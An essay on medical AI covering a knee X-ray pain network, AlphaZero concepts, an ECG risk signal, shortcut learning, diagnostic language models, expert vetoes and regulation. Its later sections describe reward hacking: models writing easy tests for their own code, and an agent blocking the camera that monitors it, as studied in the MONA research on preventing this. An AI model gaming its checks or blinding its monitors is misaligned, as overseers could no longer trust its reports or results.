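Radiologists rate osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint, with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4. In the US, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Stress or other causes outside the knee might explain the difference, or the grade, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, might miss some of the damage. Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes how a team including computer scientist Jure Leskovec looked for such damage by training a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported instead of the grade that radiologists gave.

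The network received only X-rays. The team trained it on 2,877 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and tested it on 1,295 others, with 11,320 observations of single knees over four years. Patients reported their pain in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, and Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average. The researchers recalculated this gap among patients with the same grade, and among patients with the same network score.

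| Comparison | Racial gap in pain (points) | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 | – |
| Patients with the same radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Patients with the same network score | 6.1 | 43% |

The 95% confidence intervals were 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network. The network also accounted for more of the gap in pain between income groups (32%, compared with 16% for the grade) and between education groups (30%, compared with 8%). Neither measure predicts one person's pain well, since the network's score accounted for 16% of the variation in pain and the grade for 10%.

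The researchers tested whether the network was simply detecting patients' race from the X-rays and predicting more pain for Black patients. Reported pain changed by 0.94 points with each one-point change in the network's prediction. This fell only to 0.83 when they held race, income and education constant, and to 0.77 when they instead held constant the clinic, the visit, age, sex, weight, past injuries, smoking, drinking and a few other factors. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within every racial, income and education group.

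The network's success depended partly on which patients were in the training data. When the researchers left all Black patients out of training, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. With mixed training sets of the same size, it accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade.

### Why a copy of the grade could not find the signal

Developers often train medical image models to reproduce radiologists' grades. Suppose two knees both have a grade of 1, but one is painful because of damage that the grading scale doesn't list. Telling the knees apart doesn't improve the model's training score, and giving the painful one a 2 counts as an error. A model that copied the grades perfectly would account for 9% of the racial gap in pain, the same share as the grades themselves.

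This also limits what we can learn from the concept bottlenecks that matched ordinary networks on knee X-rays. Both kinds of model predicted the radiologists' grade, which rests largely on listed features such as bone spurs. A bottleneck would probably lose more accuracy if it had to predict pain.

The pain study offers some support for this. Radiologists had scored 18 features in addition to the grade. Together, these 19 measures accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's score, and holding them constant did not weaken the link between the score and pain. The rest of the score therefore contained information about pain that the 19 measures did not. Some of that information may still come from familiar features, because radiologists had scored most of the 18 features only in people who developed visible osteoarthritis, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else.

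The researchers did use the experts' features to guide the training, by minimizing

(pain − predicted pain)² + λ × the sum of (feature − predicted feature)² over the 19 measures

As in the joint training of a concept bottleneck, the network had to learn the experts' features, but its prediction of pain didn't have to pass through them.

Nobody knows which features of the image the network used. When the researchers covered parts of an X-ray, the prediction changed most when they covered the space between the thigh bone and the shinbone. That is a sensible place to look, but the test doesn't show what the network detected there. Leskovec told Stanford HAI that "the pain is, in fact, in the knee", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, because more than half of the racial gap remained unexplained and an X-ray can also reflect aspects of a patient's life that the controls did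 not cover.

Soft-tissue damage is one candidate for the signal. *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference of MRI-defined cartilage and meniscal damage* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network can infer from plain X-rays some damage that doctors normally identify with MRI. But in the pain study, about a fifth of the observations included MRI scans, and radiologists' scores of those scans accounted for only 2% of the racial gap in pain. That study's network accounted for 52%. If the signal is soft-tissue damage, the usual MRI scores don't capture it well either.

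### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers have a better chance of extracting what a network has learned in chess, because they can test an unfamiliar idea by playing it out. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could find many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have.

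They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. The network represents every position as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues searched for a list of weights, v, that gives the chosen line a higher total at each step:

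v · z(chosen) > v · z(rejected)

Suppose, using invented numbers, the network represents a position in the chosen line as (2, 5, 1) and one in the rejected line as (2, 3, 4). The weights (0, 1, 0) give totals of 5 and 3, so they meet the condition. The method favors weights that are mostly zero, which keeps each concept simple. It can also reverse the condition to find things that AlphaZero avoided.

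Most of the resulting concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each concept from patterns in the network's response to grandmasters' games, and then from patterns in its response to AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remainder and left fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

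The novelty filter compares concepts only with a sample of games, so it may count an idea as new when grandmasters already understand it but rarely get the chance to use it.

Four grandmasters then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) name the players in their preprint as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but report the results anonymously.

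| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved, and the overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated to the same square. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The usual rules for the opening are to control the centre, bring out the pieces and protect the king. An explanation limited to those rules would fit both bishop moves about equally well and would leave out the reason for AlphaZero's choice.

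The study suggests that such teaching may be possible, but it is too small to establish much more. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, that pattern of gains and losses can't give a standard error below about 0.32, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

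The study also had no comparison group that studied ordinary AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned to expect surprising moves in general. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and nobody tested whether the grandmasters won more games afterward.

### A heart trace and a blood test

Two of the researchers behind the knee study, Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan, later worked on sudden cardiac death, which kills about 300,000 people a year in the US, according to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*. An implanted defibrillator can often prevent it, but doctors struggle to tell who needs one. The team trained a network to predict these deaths from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A referee in the *Peer Review File*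 (2026) describes 441,614 ECGs from a Swedish region, with outcomes taken from death certificates.

This time, the researchers could see at least part of what the network used. As an episode of the podcast Code & Cure explains, a second model generated realistic heartbeats and altered them step by step to raise the predicted risk, so the researchers could watch the warning signs appear. Some of these signs were already known, but one was new, a slurred end to the heartbeat's main spike in aVL, one of the standard views on an ECG.

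The team captured the slurring with two simple measures, how fast the voltage changes and how fast that rate changes. In slides for the Liver Forum, Obermeyer reports that these measures predicted sudden death or dangerous heart rhythms in Sweden, Taiwan and California, and calls the sign "pretty obvious (ex post)". A cardiologist can now look for it without the network, and a panel could add it to a written list of expert criteria if further studies support it.

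A case from Alzheimer's disease is at an earlier stage. The company Prima Mente trained a model to detect the disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, found that fragment length had the most influence on the model's decisions. A simple model that used only fragment lengths had an AUC of 0.78, and Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page adds that it also worked in an independent group of patients. This is Goodfire's own account of a pilot study, and differences in how clinics handle blood samples could also affect fragment lengths.

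### Shortcuts that look like discoveries

An unlisted signal can also be a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the outcome in the available data for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) show how easily networks learn shortcuts by training them to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans or beer. Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Nothing in a knee should reveal either habit, so the networks presumably relied on differences between clinics, equipment or groups of patients.

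This result matters for the pain study because both used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, as Dartmouth Health notes. A network that can identify beer drinkers from these images could also use irrelevant clues to predict pain, so the controls for clinic, visit and drinking are very important.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, traced a shortcut in chest X-rays to the hospital each image came from. They combined images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. A network could identify the hospital from the image alone in more than 99.9% of cases.

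A rule that uses only the hospital an X-ray came from can appear to diagnose pneumonia well. In the combined data, 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If one X-ray of each kind is picked at random, guessing that the one from Mount Sinai shows pneumonia is right for 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of pairs. In another 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and a random guess is right half the time. The total is about 86%, and Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

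Their pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images pooled from the two hospitals. Within each hospital, where the shortcut could not help, its AUC was 0.805 and 0.733. On images from Indiana University, it was 0.815, although that test included just 39 cases of pneumonia.

To confirm the cause, the researchers varied how common pneumonia was in each hospital's images while keeping the overall rate the same. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on new images from those two hospitals and worse on images from Indiana.

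### Telling a signal from a shortcut

Unlike Meehl's broken leg, these signals recur in many patients, so researchers can test them. The obvious first test is at other sites, where the knee network did reasonably well. The researchers trained it on data from four of the five clinics and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each clinic. On average, it accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. The drop from the original 43% suggests that some of that result depended on the clinics, though a smaller training set could also explain the drop.

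A shortcut can pass this test if it also appears in the outside data. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that models may use the same misleading clues in both datasets. For example, *SHORTKIT-ML* cites models that detected a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it. Hospitals everywhere use such drains, so the model would look accurate in all of them and still miss patients who have not yet been treated. Likewise, if the breathing pattern in the sepsis example came from the monitors, testing at a second hospital would expose this only if that hospital used different monitors.

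Researchers can also remove a suspected feature and see whether performance falls. *Mask of Truth* covered different parts of medical images and found strong evidence that chest X-ray models relied on irrelevant areas. It found no sign of a shortcut in detecting glaucoma from eye photographs, but a model can look at the right area and still use the wrong feature within it. *RoentMod* describes a finer tool that makes realistic changes to a chest X-ray so that researchers can see how a diagnostic model responds. The Alzheimer's researchers instead kept only the fragment lengths, which were enough to predict the disease fairly well. Their test does not show why the lengths differ between patients.

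Testing whether a feature predicts later outcomes helps to rule out features that only record what doctors already know, such as a drain, or the intensive care behind the asthma rule. In the knee study, patients whose score was worse by one standard deviation had 50% higher odds of severe pain at later visits, even when compared with patients who had the same pain at the start. The score also predicted which knees would later get a worse grade from radiologists, though only slightly. Features still need to be tested at other sites, because if a hospital treats sicker patients, the hospital's identity will predict their later outcomes as well as their current condition.

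A physical mechanism is a reason to expect the signal to hold in new places. Obermeyer suggests in his slides that scattered scar tissue disrupts the path of the electrical signal through the heart, which could slur the trace and set off a fatal rhythm. But people can think of a mechanism for almost anything. For example, someone could have explained the beer result by pointing out that heavy drinking weakens bones.

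A proposed mechanism deserves more weight if it leads to a further prediction that could prove false. The scar hypothesis predicts that scarring should show up on heart scans. According to the slides, MRI found mild, diffuse signs of scarring in 33% of high-risk patients and in no low-risk ones. The slides describe the hypothesis as hard to study because confirming it would require heart muscle samples. For the Alzheimer's test, GEN reports that fragment patterns reflect how cells package their DNA and how they die. That makes a link with disease plausible but doesn't explain why Alzheimer's would produce these particular fragment lengths.

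Even a real signal with a known cause may not help patients, and only a trial can show whether it does. The knee researchers calculated that the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement would double, from 11% to 22%, if eligibility depended on severe pain and the network's score instead of severe pain and the grade. Nobody has tested whether surgery relieves pain in the additional knees, which have little damage by the usual grade. A trial could offer surgery to a random half of these patients and compare the two groups' pain a year later.

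The ECG sign also still needs such a test. Patient Care Online (2026) advises doctors not to change their practice until the model has been through prospective studies and randomized trials. A useful trial would measure whether patients live longer when doctors act on the warning, for example by monitoring their hearts or implanting defibrillators, and researchers could run it without knowing why the trace is slurred.

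## Overseeing systems that outperform the experts

A trial can take years, and in the meantime a hospital must decide what to do when its doctors would reject an AI system's answer. The decision is easy if the doctors are usually right in such cases, but recent evidence no longer supports assuming that they are in diagnosis.

### Step-by-step diagnosis

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described the design in a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive exercise. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, requests more information, and then commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file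 answers the requests. If the patient's real doctors never ordered a certain test, the model makes up a result that fits the case, because replying "not available" would hint that the request was off track. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the patient's care would stay largely the same.

MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes another study of emergency cases, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right 67% of the time and physicians 55%.

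The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because the physicians in the preprint were all generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The *Science* study did not include specialist teams either. The journal's cases contained no healthy patients, so they couldn't show how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. Neither set of cases showed whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers there will test how well the tool sorts patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

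The study graded answers on the hard cases against diagnoses that other doctors had already reached and published. It therefore showed that the system outperformed the kind of doctor who might have to oversee it, but could not show that the system's diagnoses went beyond existing medical knowledge.

The preprint also tested whether a procedure borrowed from doctors makes a model less accurate. In this procedure, called MAI-DxO, one language model plays five roles. It keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, chooses tests to distinguish between them, argues against the leading candidate, questions expensive tests, and checks the work for consistency. With MAI-DxO, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 rose from 78.6% to 81.9%, a gain that could be due to chance, while the estimated cost of testing fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Across models from several companies, accuracy rose by an average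 of 11 percentage points.

One patient had drunk hand sanitizer while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. Without MAI-DxO, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO's panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. So expert habits can help a strong model, at least when they add questions. The panel's roles do not restrict which findings the model may use, and its answers did not have to fit a list of criteria.

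### Correct answers that doctors would reject

A system can also be right without being able to justify its answer. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three physicians and six language models work through each of nine cases by questioning a simulated patient. Another 37 physicians then scored and ranked the results. One case was a rare neurological condition that most of the physicians and models working on it missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro named it, but its reasoning was incoherent and it could not support the diagnosis with evidence.

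The physicians who ranked the answers had a reference diagnosis on the screen, so they could tell that Gemini was right. A doctor on a ward would have seen only an unusual diagnosis with poor reasons. The rankings suggest how such a doctor might react, since the logic of the questions counted at least as much as the accuracy of the diagnosis, and whether the whole answer seemed acceptable in practice counted most.

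Rejecting an unsupported diagnosis is often sensible. One of the physicians described a model that recommended large volumes of fluid for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, although the patient's heart could not have coped with them. But Gemini's answer could have been useful even without good reasons, because a doctor can treat it as a suggestion and order a test to confirm it or rule it out. This works when such a test exists, is safe and gives a result in time.

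Models also leave out things that experts consider essential. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five clinical scenarios, using 184 criteria that clinicians had written. All three models failed the same 55 of the 108 criteria that the clinicians rated critical. Each model met 32% to 42% of the critical criteria, compared with 80% or 90% of the ten rated trivial.

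In one scenario, a patient was admitted to hospital with heart failure and then developed poisoning from digoxin, a heart drug. A blood marker of heart strain had fallen from 1,240 to 680, which suggested that excess fluid was no longer the problem. All three models kept the original diagnosis and did not use the fall as evidence against it. A doctor checking the answer against the criteria would have noticed the omission.

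The figure of 55 overstates how often models fail in general. Ismail and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the three models' average score was below 60%. One obstetric scenario accounts for 33 of the 55 failures, and without it the models jointly failed 22 of 70 critical criteria, or 31%. Each model had to answer in one turn without tools. No doctors attempted the scenarios, so the results don't show that doctors would have done better.

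The obstetric scenario also shows why a simple rule can be a poor check. The pregnant patient had dangerously high blood pressure and severe asthma. Labetalol is a standard drug for high blood pressure in pregnancy but can narrow the airways of people with asthma. The clinicians wanted the models to weigh the two risks and find out how well the patient's asthma was controlled. All three models simply ruled the drug out. A hospital that checked answers against the rule "no labetalol for patients with asthma" would have accepted their answers.

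These results are compatible with Microsoft's, because a model may be better than most doctors at naming a disease and still omit important parts of a care plan. Experts can add a missing precaution without changing the rest of the answer, which is less risky than replacing the answer because its reasoning is unfamiliar.

### What a veto does to accuracy

Suppose a hospital lets doctors replace any of a model's answers that do not fit the expert criteria with their own. Suppose also that 300 of 1,000 answers do not fit, that the doctors' replacements are right half the time, and that the model is right in 85% of the 700 cases that fit. The table compares two possibilities for the other 300.

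| Correct answers | Model right in 85% of the 300 | Model right in 40% of the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 700 that fit | 595 | 595 |
| Among the 300, without a veto | 255 | 120 |
| Among the 300, with a veto | 150 | 150 |
| Total without a veto | 850 | 715 |
| Total with a veto | 745 | 745 |

The same rule costs 105 correct answers in one column and gains 30 in the other. In general, let N be the number of answers, d the share that do not fit, q the model's accuracy on those answers and e the experts' accuracy on the same cases. The veto changes the number of correct answers by

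N × d × (e − q)

The veto helps only if e is greater than q. The answers that fit cancel out because the veto doesn't change them. A doctor's accuracy on ordinary patients isn't in the formula either, and it may be much higher than e if the answers that don't fit are mostly about unusual patients. Microsoft's results don't settle whether a veto would do harm, because they give accuracy over all cases rather than over the answers that doctors would have rejected.

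Overall accuracy is occasionally enough to show that the veto could not help. Suppose a model is right in 850 of 1,000 cases. Even if all 150 mistakes were among the 300 answers that don't fit, the model would be right in half of those 300, as often as the doctors. If the model is right in only 715 cases, its accuracy on the 300 could be anything from 5% to 100%, depending on how many of its 285 mistakes are among them.

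This formula counts a correct answer about a mild illness the same as one about a fatal illness. If the model's mistakes are more dangerous than the doctors', a veto may be worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy. In the first column, the doctors get about 50% of the 300 cases wrong and the model gets about 15% wrong. The veto would then reduce total harm only if the model's average mistake were more than 3.3 times as harmful as a doctor's.

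### Why overseers need outcome data

A doctor who sees only the answers and explanations can't tell the two columns apart, because in both, 300 answers fail to fit the criteria. If the hospital judges the answers by its doctors' opinions, the veto will always seem to help, because every replacement counts as a correction. To find out which column applies, the hospital has to learn what was wrong with the patients, for example from a later biopsy.

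It needs this information only for patients on whom the doctor and the model independently disagree, because the veto changes nothing when they agree. Suppose that in the first column both are right about 125 of the 300 patients, only the model is right about 130, only the doctor is right about 25, and neither is right about 20. The loss of 105 is the difference between 130 and 25.

A large difference can be detected with few patients. Suppose the hospital learns the true diagnosis for 20 randomly chosen patients whose answers didn't fit, and decides that the model is the better kind if it was right about at least 13 of them. A model that is right 40% of the time would pass by luck in about 2% of such tests, and one that is right 85% of the time would fail in fewer than 1%. Detecting a small difference takes far more patients. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that is right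 55% of the time from doctors known to be right 50% of the time, the hospital would need nearly 800.

It also helps to record why each answer didn't fit. Suppose 200 of the 300 answers rest on the drift in breathing, and the model is right for 160 of these patients. The other 100 contradict a well-established warning, and the model is right for only 20. The doctors are right half the time in both groups.

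| Policy | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No veto | 775 |
| Veto on all 300 | 745 |
| Veto only on the 100 that contradict the warning | 805 |

A model's answer that contradicts a tested rule is different from one that relies on a sign nobody has listed. A hospital that treats the two alike can lose the benefit of both the model and the rule.

### Judging by results

An overseer could ignore the explanation and judge a system by how its answers turn out. This suits a twelve-hour forecast of sepsis, because the hospital has the result by the next day. The hospital can first record the system's forecasts without showing them to anyone. Once doctors act on the warnings, the records become harder to interpret, because a correct warning looks like a false alarm if early treatment prevents sepsis.

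When doctors veto a recommended treatment and give a different one, nobody finds out how the patient would have done with the recommended one. This leaves a gap in the records similar to the one for asthma in the pneumonia records. A randomized trial can fill it if doctors are uncertain enough about which treatment is better for the trial to be ethical.

Some outcomes arrive too late to be much help in checking a system. Predictions of ten-year survival after prostate cancer treatment take ten years to check, and by then both the treatments and the system will probably have changed. Rare fatal mistakes are hard to rule out even when results come quickly. If a system handles 3,000 patients without a fatal mistake, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the rate of such mistakes is below about 1 in 1,000. A system with a rate below that limit could still kill hundreds of people if it were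 used for a million patients.

Training a system on results is also risky if the system can influence how they are measured. A model that writes both a computer program and its tests can score well by writing easy tests. A diagnostic system that chooses which tests to run could learn to avoid any that might contradict its first guess. Using a measurement the system can't influence, such as survival recorded by someone else, prevents this kind of manipulation, but the results still take time to arrive.

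### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for systems that take several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for everything that follows from it. If r is the measured reward at each step, the training signal for step t is, in its simplest form,

r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + …

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment of how useful the step is likely to be:

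r_t + approval_t

The overseer can think far ahead when judging a step, but must not base the approval on what actually happens after it. The system therefore gains nothing from an early step that secretly makes a later reward easier to get, unless the overseer approves of that step.

The researchers tested MONA on three kinds of task. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, while MONA rewarded the tests based on a judge's opinion of them. In another, a simulated agent that had to push boxes could increase its reward by blocking the camera monitoring it.

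Agents trained with MONA scored lower on the training reward, but they avoided the cheating strategies and did better by the standard the researchers cared about. Nobody wanted the strategies they avoided in these tasks, so the lower score doesn't show how much useful capability the method would lose elsewhere.

That loss could be large if the overseer doesn't understand why a good step is good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that watching a patient's breathing for another hour leads to the right decision 80% of the time, and an immediate blood test 70% of the time. A physician who has never heard of the breathing pattern expects waiting to work only 50% of the time, so training favours the blood test, and the right decision becomes 10 percentage points less likely. An overseer could fail to approve AlphaZero's odd-looking bishop moves for the same reason.

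Physicians can learn from past results and approve the better step in later training. But if they approve whatever scored well without finding out why, they bring back the incentive the method was meant to remove. Approval also takes a lot of expert time, and a developer who trains another model to imitate the experts' approval may give the system a new target to exploit. The method makes most sense where a hidden plan could do serious damage and overseers understand the individual steps well.

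### Adding tested signs to the expert list

Experts can also change the criteria. In the example with three groups of answers, a panel could investigate the breathing pattern and add it to the list if it passed the tests that separate a real signal from a shortcut. The 200 answers that rest on it would then fit the criteria, and the veto would apply only to the other 100. The hospital would get 805 correct answers without having to trust the model about each patient. Doctors could also look for the pattern themselves, as they now can with the slurred heartbeat.

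This approach depends on turning the signal into something a person can name and measure. No one has yet managed to do that with the knee network's signal. A system may also combine hundreds of weak signs, none of which would be worth adding on its own. Using one model to solve the problem and another to explain it does not help, because the second model can cite familiar signs instead of the ones the first used.

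A longer list can also create false confidence. If the system mentions a patient's breathing pattern but relied on something else, its explanation will fit the criteria better than before. The panel would have to repeat its tests when hospitals change their monitors, and a model that improves every few months may depend on different signs before the panel finishes testing.

The three approaches largely complement each other. Results show which unfamiliar answers deserve attention, and investigating those answers can add to the expert list. Approval can limit what a system learns to do while that work is unfinished. None of them removes the need to decide about the current patient. When an answer doesn't fit, a confirmatory test or a second opinion may be the best available response.

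### What the law requires of explanations

US law gives developers a reason to base recommendations on grounds familiar to experts, but does not require them to. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must use medical information to support a health professional's decision, and must not analyse medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

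The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's logic, underlying data and validation results in plain language. It also interprets "medical information about a patient" as the kind of information that clinicians normally discuss and whose relevance to the decision is well understood and accepted. This comes close to requiring grounds that experts already accept. Fever and lactate would qualify, but a drift in breathing that clinicians have not yet described would not. A system that analysed the monitor's signal would fail the first condition anyway.

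Software that fails these conditions is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device. Depending on the risk, the developer may have to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. An unfamiliar basis for the answer can be acceptable if the evidence of performance is good enough. Fitting the expert criteria is therefore part of one way to avoid device regulation, not a general requirement for using AI in medicine.

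The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has broader rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Under Article 13, developers must make such a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions for use must cover its accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026 for some high-risk systems and August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone both dates.

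Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to a list of uses that includes sorting emergency patients by urgency, but not to every AI medical device.

None of these articles requires the system to base its answers on grounds that experts already accept. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override an answer, but it doesn't require them to do so whenever the answer fails to fit their criteria. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system, but the article doesn't mention the opposite mistake of overriding it too often. To detect that mistake, a hospital would have to keep the answers its doctors rejected and compare them with what later happened to the patients.
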